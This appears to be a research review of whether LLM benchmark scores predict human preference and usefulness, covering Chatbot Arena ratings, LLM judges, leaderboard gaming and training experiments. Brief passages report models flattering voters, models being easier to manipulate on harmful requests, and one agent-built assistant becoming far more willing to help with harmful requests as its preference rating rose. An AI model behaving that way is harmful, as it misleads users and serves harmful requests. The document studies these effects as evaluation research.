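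The rise of more than 30 points since GPT-5.2 is too large to be noise. Yang and colleagues attribute it to better training in using computers, browsers and connected apps. GPT-5.2 was also the only model that sometimes ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The latest gain, however, may be noise. If the two newest models' scores on the same task typically differ by 10 points in either direction, the standard error of the average difference is 10/√169, or about 0.8 points, which is more than the gain itself. OpenAI's published confidence intervals account for variation between repeated attempts at a task but not for the choice of tasks, so they can't rule this out. With both models at their highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at $9.65 per attempt and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04, so a buyer relying on LifeVal would choose the older model.

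The survey covered 148 kinds of activity, so 169 tasks can't follow its weights closely unless they leave out many kinds. OpenAI has not released the tasks, so outsiders can't check which kinds are missing or whether the rubrics reward what a user would care about. The published examples are a poor substitute because they seem to be ones on which models did unusually well. *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准* (杨, 2026), written for the Chinese news site DoNews, lists scores for three of them, all above 90% and well over any model's average.

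On 30 LifeVal tasks, human graders gave an average score of 83.6% and GPT-5.6 gave 84.2%, with a correlation of 0.86. All 30 responses came from GPT-5.5, so the comparison doesn't test whether GPT-5.6 grades its own responses leniently. OpenAI also says it used LifeVal over the past year to guide improvements to its models, so a higher score is weaker evidence that they have improved at other tasks. Testing the models on new tasks of the same kind could show how much of the gain carries over.

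The paper also reports results only for OpenAI's models, not for other companies' assistants. OpenAI has reasons to keep the tasks private, since they contain people's personal histories and publishing them would risk contamination. But a developer can release some tasks and hold back the rest. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks in *GDPval*, its benchmark of professional work, along with an automated grader that anyone can use. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* has 80 public cases and 400 hidden ones.

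## Benchmark scores compared with human preference across many models

Benchmark scores might indicate which assistant is better even if the benchmark looks nothing like the requests people make. Researchers can test this by scoring a set of models on benchmarks, asking people to choose between the same models' responses to open-ended requests, and checking whether people more often choose the models with higher scores.

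### Four Llama 2 models

The study by Schaeffer and colleagues is the most direct evidence for what buyers tend to assume, that higher benchmark scores mean a more useful assistant. It covers four chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers adjusted in training, and a network's size is usually given as its parameter count.) The researchers collected 160 scores for each model from standard benchmarks such as GSM8K, HellaSwag and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from nutrition to law.

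In 11,291 single-turn exchanges and 2,081 longer conversations, 2,104 paid annotators compared the models' responses with GPT-3.5's. At least three annotators judged each comparison. The requests included one for a minestrone soup recipe and one for a friendlier way to say "I need you to stop parking in my space". Averaging the votes by type of request gave each model 55 human scores.

Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most of the human scores. HellaSwag and several MMLU subjects had some of the highest average correlations. A task in which the model must follow an instruction that goes against its default behavior, as users often need it to do, also ranked among the highest.

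The exceptions included open question answering and language assistance, where human preferences were unrelated to scores on most benchmarks. The lack of a relationship for language assistance matters because it covers requests like the message about the parking space, and people often ask ChatGPT to edit text. On safety, and on requests meant to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, the correlations were mostly negative, so models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse against GPT-3.5. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to manipulate, or that the safety tests may not be very good.

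The summarisation results matter most to the product team. TLDR, which uses ROUGE to score a model's summaries of Reddit posts, fell into a small group of benchmarks that were broadly uncorrelated with the rest, as did Kth Sentence, which also uses ROUGE. Schaeffer and colleagues don't list XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, among the exceptions, so it probably belonged to the large group that rose along with the human scores. The study therefore offers mixed support for ROUGE, although its results are favourable to benchmarks in general.

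### What four models can show

Each of these correlations comes from only four points, one per model, so Pearson's r has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, every value of r from −1 to 1 is equally likely with four models, so r will be 0.8 or more one time in ten. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a benchmark that was pure noise would match the annotators' ranking perfectly one time in 24. Pairing 160 such benchmarks with 55 human scores would produce about 370 perfect matches by chance.

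Model size, unlike chance, could explain why nearly all of the correlations were positive. The four models were trained on the same amount of text in much the same way, and larger models tend to be better at most things. A benchmark score and a human rating that both improve with size will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, just as foot size and vocabulary correlate in children because both increase with age. The study is good evidence that larger Llama 2 models score higher on benchmarks and that people prefer them, but it provides very little evidence about whether benchmarks predict which of two same-sized models people will prefer.

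Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to predict the human scores from the benchmarks. They fitted a linear formula to about 150 benchmark scores from three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's human scores, and repeated this for each model in turn. The predictions were mostly close, but predictions from the number of parameters might have been just as close, and they warn against reading too much into such a small sample.

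They also used singular value decomposition to break the table of correlations into its underlying patterns, found three, and took this to mean that three dimensions underlie the results. But four models can't produce more than three patterns. Calculating Pearson's r involves subtracting each measure's average, after which a measure's four values add up to zero and any three of them determine the fourth. Random numbers would also have given three patterns. One pattern was much larger than the others, which the arithmetic doesn't explain, but that pattern could reflect model size as easily as general ability.

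### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

To separate these explanations, researchers need votes on many more models, and the main source is a public website described in *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). A visitor types any request and sees responses from two anonymous models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it. Between April 2023 and January 2024, about 90,000 people cast some 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

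The share of votes that a model wins depends on its opponents, so Arena doesn't rank models by this share. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their ratings. On the scale that Arena uses, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and B wins 60% against model C, each rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(60/40), or about 70.4 points. A is then about 141 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of the votes between them, even if the site never showed them together.

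A model rated 100 points higher than another should win 64% of votes between them, and one rated 20 points higher should win 53%. The product team could run its own blind vote on requests from its users. Ignoring ties, it would need about 100 votes for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 64% at the usual significance level, and nearly 2,200 to detect 53%.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is not quite right for related models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that the predicted odds between versions of the same model are too close to even, by about 9% on a logarithmic scale. This error is small, since a new version predicted to win 60% of votes against the old one would actually win about 61%.

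Voters' carefulness probably matters more. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to rejudge a sample of the comparisons, spending three to five minutes on each and checking facts with a search engine. Visitors agreed with a given student 73–83% of the time, while two students agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. Most of the difference came from visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the visitors' votes against Llama 2 13B but 87–89% of the students', so overlooking errors made the models seem closer than they were. GPT-4 Turbo was far stronger than its opponents in this check, and visitors might agree less with careful judges when two models are nearly equal.

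Arena's ratings also average over very different requests. Chiang and colleagues took 30 requests on each of several topics and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4's answers with Llama 2 70B's. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% of the time on film recommendations, so someone looking for a film would have gained little from the much higher-rated model.

The voters are not typical users either. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns. Arena later limited requests to 12,000 characters, probably too few for a 14-page lease. Voters also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes rising standards among people who judge responses, so more votes for "both are bad" would not necessarily mean that models had got worse.

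### Benchmarks built to agree with Arena

A new model needs thousands of votes before its Arena rating settles, so developers want benchmarks that predict its place on Arena within hours. By 2024, some ordinary benchmarks did this fairly well. In *Project MPG* (2024), MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.77 with Arena ratings. The correlation was 0.91 for *LiveBench* (2024), which has newer and harder questions.

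Other benchmarks aim at Arena more deliberately. MixEval collects questions that people have asked on the web and finds similar items in existing benchmarks, so it can still score models against known answers. Most of the others use an LLM judge:

- Arena-Hard uses 500 difficult requests from Arena itself. The judge compares each response with one from a fixed baseline model.
- AlpacaEval works in a similar way with other instructions. Its length-controlled version estimates which response the judge would have preferred if both had been equally long.
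- WildBench, whose 1,024 tasks come from real conversations, gives the judge a checklist for each task, with about 11 items on average.

*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced Arena-Hard, compared several of these with Arena's ranking of 20 leading models. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Arena-Hard and 0.88 for length-controlled AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard's correlation with an Arena ranking ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 depending on which language model did the judging, and combining two judges raised it to 0.97.

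Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) report in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that WildBench scores explain 94% of the variation in Arena ratings. Their own results show that WildBench scores can still differ from human preferences. They further trained a small assistant in different ways, then compared the new versions with the original on WildBench and in conversations with 283 people. One version beat the original 55% of the time on WildBench but only 51% of the time with people, a result indistinguishable from a tie. A better version won 68% of the time on WildBench and 58% with people.

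WildBench ranked the versions in the same order as people did but showed larger gains for both improvements. One possible reason is that Suh and colleagues had used LLM judges to reward the assistants during training. They used different judges for the final test to limit this problem, but different language models may still favor similar responses. The people also held whole conversations, whereas WildBench scores only the next response.

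LLM judges have agreed less with people when ranking more recent models. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) compared judge-based rankings with Arena's and found an average Kendall's τ of 0.48, which means they put about 74% of pairs of models in the same order. Arena-Hard's figure in 2024 was 0.85, or about 93% of pairs. Comparing every model with a single baseline explains little of the disagreement with people, because rankings made that way agreed closely with those from judging every pair of models (an average τ of 0.90). The 2024 comparison used different models and requests, so it isn't clear how much of the fall is due to the judges.

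### How agreement depends on the models compared

A benchmark's published correlation with Arena also depends heavily on which models its developers include. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) tested this with more than 50 benchmarks and over 200 models. For 20 models chosen at random, the τ between MMLU and Arena was 0.76, so the model people prefer would score higher on MMLU in about 88% of pairs. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a popular ranking of openly available models, had a τ of only 0.36 with Arena, which means the two would agree on 68% of pairs.

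Agreement was lower among models ranked close together than among models chosen at random, and it was often low for the top few models even when it was high across the whole range. Perlitz and colleagues say that benchmarks almost never agree on the top three. The earlier formula for similar models shows that the narrower range of ability would lower agreement by itself.

Correlations are also unstable when they are calculated from only a few models. Perlitz and colleagues found that the rank correlation (τ) between Arena and MT-Bench, an early benchmark with an LLM judge, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on how many models they included. They recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models and reporting separate results for groups of models ranked close together.

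The rank correlation between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Arena was 0.88 in the comparison that introduced Arena-Hard, but only 0.30 in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024). Someone who read only one of these papers could conclude that AlpacaEval was an excellent guide to human preference or a poor one.

Researchers still report agreement between benchmarks and human preference based on very few models. *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated test of assistants that research a topic on the web, had a rank correlation of 0.94 with Arena's votes on search assistants, but it covered only six models. The two rankings differed only in the order of two adjacent models. Pearson's r was 0.74, which is not statistically significant for six models. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between benchmark scores and user satisfaction for seven audio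 models. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.27 to 0.98.

How closely benchmark scores match preferences also depends on whose preferences they are. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* tested several sets of preferences, and for one of them, a model's average accuracy across all the benchmarks had almost no predictive value.

### Ten assistants built from the same model

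The newest comparison avoids the main weakness of the Llama 2 study by using models that are all the same size. For *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same pretrained model from NVIDIA and six days to turn it into an assistant. Each agent chose its training data and methods. The researchers tested the ten assistants on 20 benchmarks and, mostly following Arena's design, collected blind votes on the assistants online and at an AI conference in October 2026.

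Each assistant's score was the median, over 12 benchmarks, of the share of the gap it had closed between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's own assistant. These scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings, with a rough 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.93. The assistants were similar in size, so size can't explain the correlation. Benchmark scores therefore seem somewhat useful for predicting which of several similar-sized assistants people will prefer, although these assistants varied more in quality than the leading commercial models do.

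The individual benchmarks differed greatly:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with votes |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | Real requests, with an LLM judge | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard | Hard requests from Arena, with an LLM judge | 0.85 |
| SciCode | Programming for science | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 | Competition maths | 0.10 |
| HMMT February 2026 | Competition maths | −0.30 |

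With ten assistants, a correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could easily be chance, so neither maths result shows that maths is irrelevant. Still, the assistant with the highest AIME score, 66.7%, came eighth in the votes. It had trained on long chains of reasoning, and in 8.6% of its responses to voters, the reasoning used up the whole length limit, so the website had to prompt it separately for an answer. It might have ranked higher in a product with a higher limit, but users would have had to wait longer.

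Some benchmark scores were low because of formatting. GPQA Diamond requires each answer to end with a line in a fixed form, such as "Answer: B". One assistant omitted this line from 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%. A person reading those answers would not have cared about the missing line, and the score was almost useless as a measure of how much science the assistant knew.

The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. Eight of the ten assistants moved closer to NVIDIA's in the human ratings, while their benchmark progress changed by a median of only two points. The changes in benchmarks and ratings showed no clear correlation (−0.19). This is weak evidence against a connection, since the benchmark changes were small and a rough 95% interval runs from −0.73 to 0.50. But a buyer deciding whether to upgrade is interested in how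 changes to the same assistant affect its usefulness, and the correlation of 0.73 between different assistants isn't enough to predict that.

In the most striking case, an assistant gained 68 points relative to NVIDIA's in the human ratings but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers were no longer in the format the scoring programs required. It also became much more likely to help with harmful requests, and its score on StrongREJECT, which tests for this, rose from 2.6 to 24.5. Ordinary voters seldom make such requests, so a preference rating can rise while an assistant becomes less safe.

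### Length and formatting

Voters in Huang and colleagues' study usually preferred the longer of two responses, which won 72% of the votes that had a winner. Its share rose with the difference in length, from 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other response to 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Voters also favoured responses with bulleted or numbered lists.

A longer response may be more helpful because it covers something a short one leaves out, or it may just be padded. Padding matters little to voters, who can skim two responses and vote, but someone who has to act on a response has to find the relevant part. *LiveBench* describes another possible effect of style. Google's Gemini 1.5 models did better on Arena than their LiveBench scores would suggest, perhaps because people liked their writing style. People may also vote for responses that flatter them, and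 flattery became a problem in one released product.

Arena tries to correct for style by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length, headings, lists and bold text. The corrected ratings estimate which assistant would win if both responses had the same style. In Huang and colleagues' data, the correction reduced the spread between the ten assistants from 365 points to 208. NVIDIA's assistant led the best of the ten by 21 points before the correction and was level with it afterward.

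Correcting the ratings for length doesn't necessarily make them a better measure of usefulness. If an assistant's responses are longer because they answer the whole question, the correction removes deserved credit. It may also fail to remove all of the benefit of length. The lowest-rated assistant's responses initially had a median length of 61 tokens. After its agent saw the votes, the median rose to 508 tokens, and the assistant's corrected rating went from 207 points below NVIDIA's to 35 below. Many of its early responses were probably too short to help anyone. Another assistant cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place, so voters didn't reward length alone.

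Correcting both the Arena-Hard benchmark and Arena's ranking for style raised the rank correlation between them from 0.95 to 0.99. But a benchmark and human voters can agree closely and still both miss a wrong date in a well-organised answer.

### Private testing and Llama 4

Once an Arena rating became valuable publicity, developers had a reason to raise it for its own sake. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied about two million Arena votes and found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested at least 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, but they disclose this, and some of their evidence comes from experiments on the site.

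In one experiment, the same model submitted twice under different names received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, larger than the 17-point gap, so random variation was enough to move a model several places.

With a standard error of about 11 points, the best of 27 identical models would on average be rated about 22 points too high, through the same luck that inflates the best of 20 benchmark scores. The gain is larger if the versions differ in quality. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's own tests, and they scored 1,097 and 1,059. Choosing the version that people like more is normal product development, and that part of the gain should last, but the part that comes from luck disappears when the chosen version gets new votes.

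Companies whose models appear often on Arena collect more of its requests, which they can use for training. Some requests recur word for word, as 7.3% of those from December 2024 did in January 2025. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model on data that differed only in how much came from Arena. The version trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, while the version trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. The 70% version scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 65.9% compared with 66.5%.

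*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that training a model on Chatbot Arena data helped it win more comparisons but didn't raise its MMLU score, and interprets this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. But MMLU consists of exam questions, and practice on real requests could make an assistant better at handling them without teaching it any more law or chemistry. The winners were also chosen by an LLM judge, GPT-4o, so the experiment can't show whether people would have found the new responses more helpful.

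Meta advertised an Arena result for Llama 4 Maverick that came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version developers could download ranked far lower once Arena had tested it, so a company that chose Llama 4 for its high place on Arena would have installed a different model from the one voters had rated.

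## Training experiments: raising benchmark scores and checking assistant quality

Two finished models usually differ in size, training data and developer, so it is hard to tell why the one with higher benchmark scores also wins more votes. Training experiments avoid much of this problem because researchers take several copies of one model, train each differently, and compare them on benchmarks and open-ended requests.

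Most of these experiments end with human ratings or an LLM judge's verdicts, so they test the quality of responses and not their usefulness.

### Public tasks or customers' requests

In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, Ouyang and colleagues trained copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on two public collections, FLAN and T0. These collections combine many NLP tasks with written instructions, so a translation exercise begins with a request to translate. The researchers trained each copy on about a million examples. They trained another copy, the demonstration model, on contractors' answers to about 13,000 prompts, then applied RLHF to it to produce InstructGPT.

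Contractors compared each model's answers with the demonstration model's, so a model preferred 50% of the time would be as good as the demonstration model. The requests came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data.

| Model | Further training | Win rate against the demonstration model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors' answers, then RLHF | 73.4% |
| FLAN model | Public tasks | 29.8% |
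| T0 model | Public tasks | 26.8% |

The demonstration model beat both models trained on public tasks even though, unlike InstructGPT, it had no RLHF. Training on answers to 13,000 suitable prompts improved responses more than training on a million examples of standard tasks did. Contractors also preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger and would normally do far better on benchmarks.

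Training on public tasks still helped. Contractors rated the FLAN and T0 models above plain GPT-3, and about level with GPT-3 when it was given a few well-chosen examples before each request. In the same year, training Google's Flan-PaLM on academic tasks also improved people's ratings of its answers to open-ended requests. Training on standard tasks can therefore improve an assistant for its users, but in OpenAI's experiment it helped much less than training on the kinds of request customers made.

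Ouyang and colleagues gave two reasons for the difference. First, public datasets favour tasks that a program can easily score, whereas customers mostly wanted new text or ideas. Second, it is hard to make these datasets as varied as real requests.

The comparison favoured InstructGPT in one respect, because the test requests, like many of its training prompts, came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT. InstructGPT also beat plain GPT-3 on requests customers had written for GPT-3, and with contractors who had produced none of the training data. But the FLAN and T0 models were rated on the kind of request people sent to InstructGPT, so they might have done better with other users. On the other hand, the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one their reward model scored highest, which should have raised the contractors' ratings of FLAN and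 T0.

### The alignment tax

RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability on some tasks that comes from training a model to do what people want.

The researchers reduced the loss in benchmark scores by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training, so the model was also trained to predict ordinary text between updates that raised the reward. Its HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, but its scores on SQuAD, DROP and translation stayed below. Contractors liked its answers about as much as before. The researchers also tried a stronger penalty for drifting away from the demonstration model, but this lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores.

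A buyer who compared the two models on those three benchmarks would have chosen GPT-3, although contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. The lower translation score would matter to someone who mainly needed translations. But when customers asked for summaries or answers based on a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It was more reliable on these tasks, which are similar to SQuAD and DROP, even though it scored lower on both benchmarks.

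### One model and twelve datasets

Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, criticised earlier work, including Google's on Flan-PaLM, for largely neglecting open-ended requests. They trained copies of Meta's LLaMA 13B on twelve instruction datasets and tested every copy on benchmarks and on 805 open-ended instructions. For the latter, GPT-4 judged whether each answer was better than one from an older OpenAI model. These are some of the results:

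| Training data | MMLU | HumanEval (programming) | Win rate on open-ended instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 28.6 | not tested |
| Flan V2 (public tasks) | 50.6 | 16.8 | 3.2% |
| Open Assistant (conversations written by people) | 43.3 | 31.9 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT (users' conversations with chatbots) | 49.3 | 34.1 | 70.5% |

Of the twelve datasets, the public tasks in Flan V2 produced the highest MMLU score and the lowest win rate. Across all twelve, MMLU and win rate had a correlation of 0.21, with a rough 95% interval from −0.42 to 0.70. The copies all had the same size and pretraining, which removes two of the main reasons MMLU agrees with human votes across finished models.

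HumanEval had a stronger correlation, at 0.72 (roughly 0.24 to 0.91). This may be because people ask chatbots for help with programming as well as with letters and stories, so a model trained on their conversations learns to do both.

GPT-4's preference for long answers probably exaggerates how bad the Flan V2 model was. Win rate had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Example answers in Flan V2 average 31 tokens, while those in ShareGPT average 358. A model that has learned to answer in 31 tokens will write poor essays but may be fine for quick factual questions.

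Human annotators sometimes disagreed with GPT-4. When GPT-4 was the judge, a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on answers from OpenAI's models had a higher win rate than a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data. But annotators found more of the larger model's answers acceptable, meaning the answers dealt with the request and had no significant errors or repetition.

### Models that imitate ChatGPT

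An assistant can also earn high ratings from people while its benchmark scores stay the same. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA and other models mostly on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers to 255 requests with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

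Yet the training did not improve the models' scores on MMLU, HumanEval or Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. On Natural Questions, LLaMA 13B dropped from 20% to 15%. To raise this score, the researchers trained the same model on about 6,000 similar questions with ChatGPT's answers, and it reached 27%, close to ChatGPT's 31%.

The conversations had mostly taught the models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA without this training also used one 13% of the time, and the model with the most training did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but the content was completely wrong. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss the errors. The researchers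 had left out programming requests because crowd workers couldn't reliably check the answers.

The crowd workers were partly right, though. Before imitation training, LLaMA often failed to follow instructions at all, so an imitation model was a better assistant than the model it came from. But it was much worse than ChatGPT for someone who needed correct facts. Some of the drop on Natural Questions may also be due to the scoring, which accepts only an exact match, so a correct answer inside a full sentence could count as wrong.

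Test conditions may also explain why two similar experiments had different MMLU results. Wang and colleagues' copy of LLaMA gained seven points after training on ShareGPT, whereas Gudibande and colleagues found no improvement from similar data. Gudibande and colleagues showed each model five example questions with answers before the test, and Wang and colleagues showed none. Without examples, a model that hasn't been instruction-tuned may lose points because it doesn't answer in the way the test requires. Instruction tuning can fix this without adding knowledge, which would raise the score without improving answers to users' factual questions.

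### Does practising mathematics make a better assistant?

Mathematics is a convenient subject for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Whether the benefit extends to other requests depends partly on the training method.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. They trained one copy to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers.

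| Training | MATH500 (competition problems) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4 | 69.2 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 85.0 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 87.8 | 70.0 |

The two trained copies had similar mathematics scores, so those scores alone would not have shown that one had become much worse at following instructions. Training a model to imitate worked solutions can still help with other kinds of reasoning. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports consistent gains, but only from solutions with long chains of reasoning.

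IFEval is itself a benchmark, so Huan and colleagues' result doesn't show how the copies would handle ordinary requests. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of the smaller Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on about 5,000 prompts each, varying whether the prompts were mathematical or open-ended and whether the reward came from checking the answer or from a reward model that predicts human preferences. LLM judges scored the open-ended responses.

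| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 26.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Correct answers | 79.8 | 64.2 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 65.8 | 34.3 |
| Half of each | Reward model | 78.6 | 76.6 | 54.0 |
| Open-ended | Reward model | 79.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with checked answers more than doubled the Arena-Hard score of a model that had only been pretrained. It also cut the share of Arena-Hard responses that ran on until they hit the length limit from 25.6% to 3.2%. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer, which commercial assistants can already do.

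Yin and colleagues also trained a small Llama model that was already instruction-tuned. Training on mathematics problems with checked answers raised its Arena-Hard score only from 26.0 to 27.2, while training on open-ended prompts with the reward model raised it to 45.9. This experiment is closer to the product team's situation because the team's current model is already an assistant. If a supplier improved such a model's mathematics in this way, its responses to other requests might barely improve.

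Gains did carry over in the opposite direction: open-ended training improved Qwen's MATH500 score almost as much as mathematics training did, although only 4.4% of the open-ended prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. The model made fewer reasoning errors, so it hadn't just learned the required answer format. Its HumanEval score also rose, from 58.5 to 82.3. Training on preferences therefore doesn't have to impose an alignment tax on mathematics or programming. Yin and colleagues didn't test translation or answering questions about a passage, the tasks on which InstructGPT's losses had remained.

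Their experiment had no human raters, and a reward model that predicts preferences may favor the same kinds of answers as an LLM judge. When they replaced the judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model trained on open-ended prompts still beat the one trained on mathematics with checked answers, but its lead on Arena-Hard shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, did include a human evaluation. They found that several publicly available models trained heavily on mathematics did poorly on chat benchmarks, and they tried teaching models to reason about everyday requests instead. In training, the models wrote a plan before responding to each of about 7,500 real requests, and a reward model scored the response. Human raters preferred one of these models, with 8 billion parameters, to a version trained the same way but without the planning,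 and also to Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

MMLU scores would not have shown this kind of improvement. The best of the new models started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Supervised training and then reinforcement learning raised its WildBench score from −7.0 to 50.4, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its score on a revised version of MMLU was 70.0 both before and after this training.

### Practising with simulated users

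Real users often explain what they want over several messages. Suh and colleagues trained assistants in conversations of up to five turns, with another language model playing the user. Their two main versions of the assistant, whose results with people and on WildBench differed so much, had the same starting model and training method and differed only in the simulated user.

For one version, the simulator was an ordinary language model instructed to behave like a person. For the other, the researchers trained the simulator on messages that real people had sent to OpenAI's models. In both cases the simulator had a goal, such as getting a text rewritten concisely, that the assistant could learn only from the conversation. Two LLM judges that were given the goal scored each conversation, and the assistant learned to raise the score.

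The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100 in conversations with that simulator, but there was no detectable difference between it and the original assistant in the trial with people. People preferred the version trained with the realistic simulator.

A model role-playing a user tends to be cooperative and write clear, well-organised messages. Real people leave things out and write ambiguously, and the realistic simulator had learned to do the same. Using a larger model for the role-playing didn't produce a significantly better assistant, but using a larger realistic simulator did.

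Developers could have found the problem before recruiting anyone, because the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 with the realistic simulator, while the other assistant scored 82.5. A benchmark that uses the same simulated user as the training can therefore miss a weakness that would show up with a different simulator.

People in the trial wrote blog posts, creative writing or personal statements with the assistants. At each turn, they chose between two responses and continued from the one they preferred. But they had picked their topics from a list and didn't need the finished text for anything. On WildBench, the better assistant had its largest advantages over the role-play version in creative writing, role-playing and editing. Its numerical accuracy and the correctness of its code didn't differ significantly from the original assistant's, so mathematics and programming benchmarks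 would probably not have shown the improvement that people noticed.

### Which mixtures improved both

Training on both standard tasks and open-ended requests usually keeps most of the gains from each. Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B on a mixture of seven datasets, including public tasks and ShareGPT. Compared with training on ShareGPT alone, the mixture raised the score on school maths problems from 27.0 to 40.5 and left MMLU unchanged at 49.3. The win rate on open-ended instructions fell from 70.5% to 56.5%, still far above the 3.2% from training on Flan V2. Bhaskar and colleagues improved both chat and mathematics by training on equal numbers of prompts of each kind.

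The order of training also matters. When Yin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with checked answers and then on open-ended prompts with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500 and 80.3 on Arena-Hard, both higher than after either kind of training alone. But it scored 48.8 on AlpacaEval, compared with 61.2 after open-ended training alone, so which training is best can depend on which test of open-ended responses is used.

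The product team should therefore ask its supplier how the new model gained its two points. If the supplier only added news summaries to the training data, these experiments give little reason to expect better help with emails or career advice. If the supplier also trained the model on a wide range of real requests, with rewards based on people's preferences, better help with those tasks is more likely, though the summarization score is poor evidence of it. A two-point gain may also be too small to attribute to any change in training. Yin and colleagues ran their half-and-half training twice with different random seeds, and the two models' scores differed by up to 2.1 points on most benchmarks and by 4 points on GPQA Diamond.

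## Laboratory experiments in which people get answers with different models

The judges in most of those training experiments only rated responses. In another kind of experiment, people use a model's responses to complete a task, such as answering a quiz question or finding an instruction in a manual, and researchers mark the result. Each person works with one of several models, so the researchers can check whether people do best with the model that does best by itself.

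### Five tasks with early models

Lee, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*, ran the first broad test of this kind. They built simple applications for five tasks (conversation, quizzes, crosswords, correcting summaries and writing metaphors) and recorded 1,015 sessions in which crowd workers used one of four models. Davinci was a version of GPT-3 without instruction tuning, while TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were instruction-tuned. The fourth, Jumbo, came from AI21 Labs.

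In the quiz, 342 people answered questions from MMLU, half of them with a model's help. In the crossword task, 350 people worked on a puzzle for half an hour and then rated how helpful the model was.

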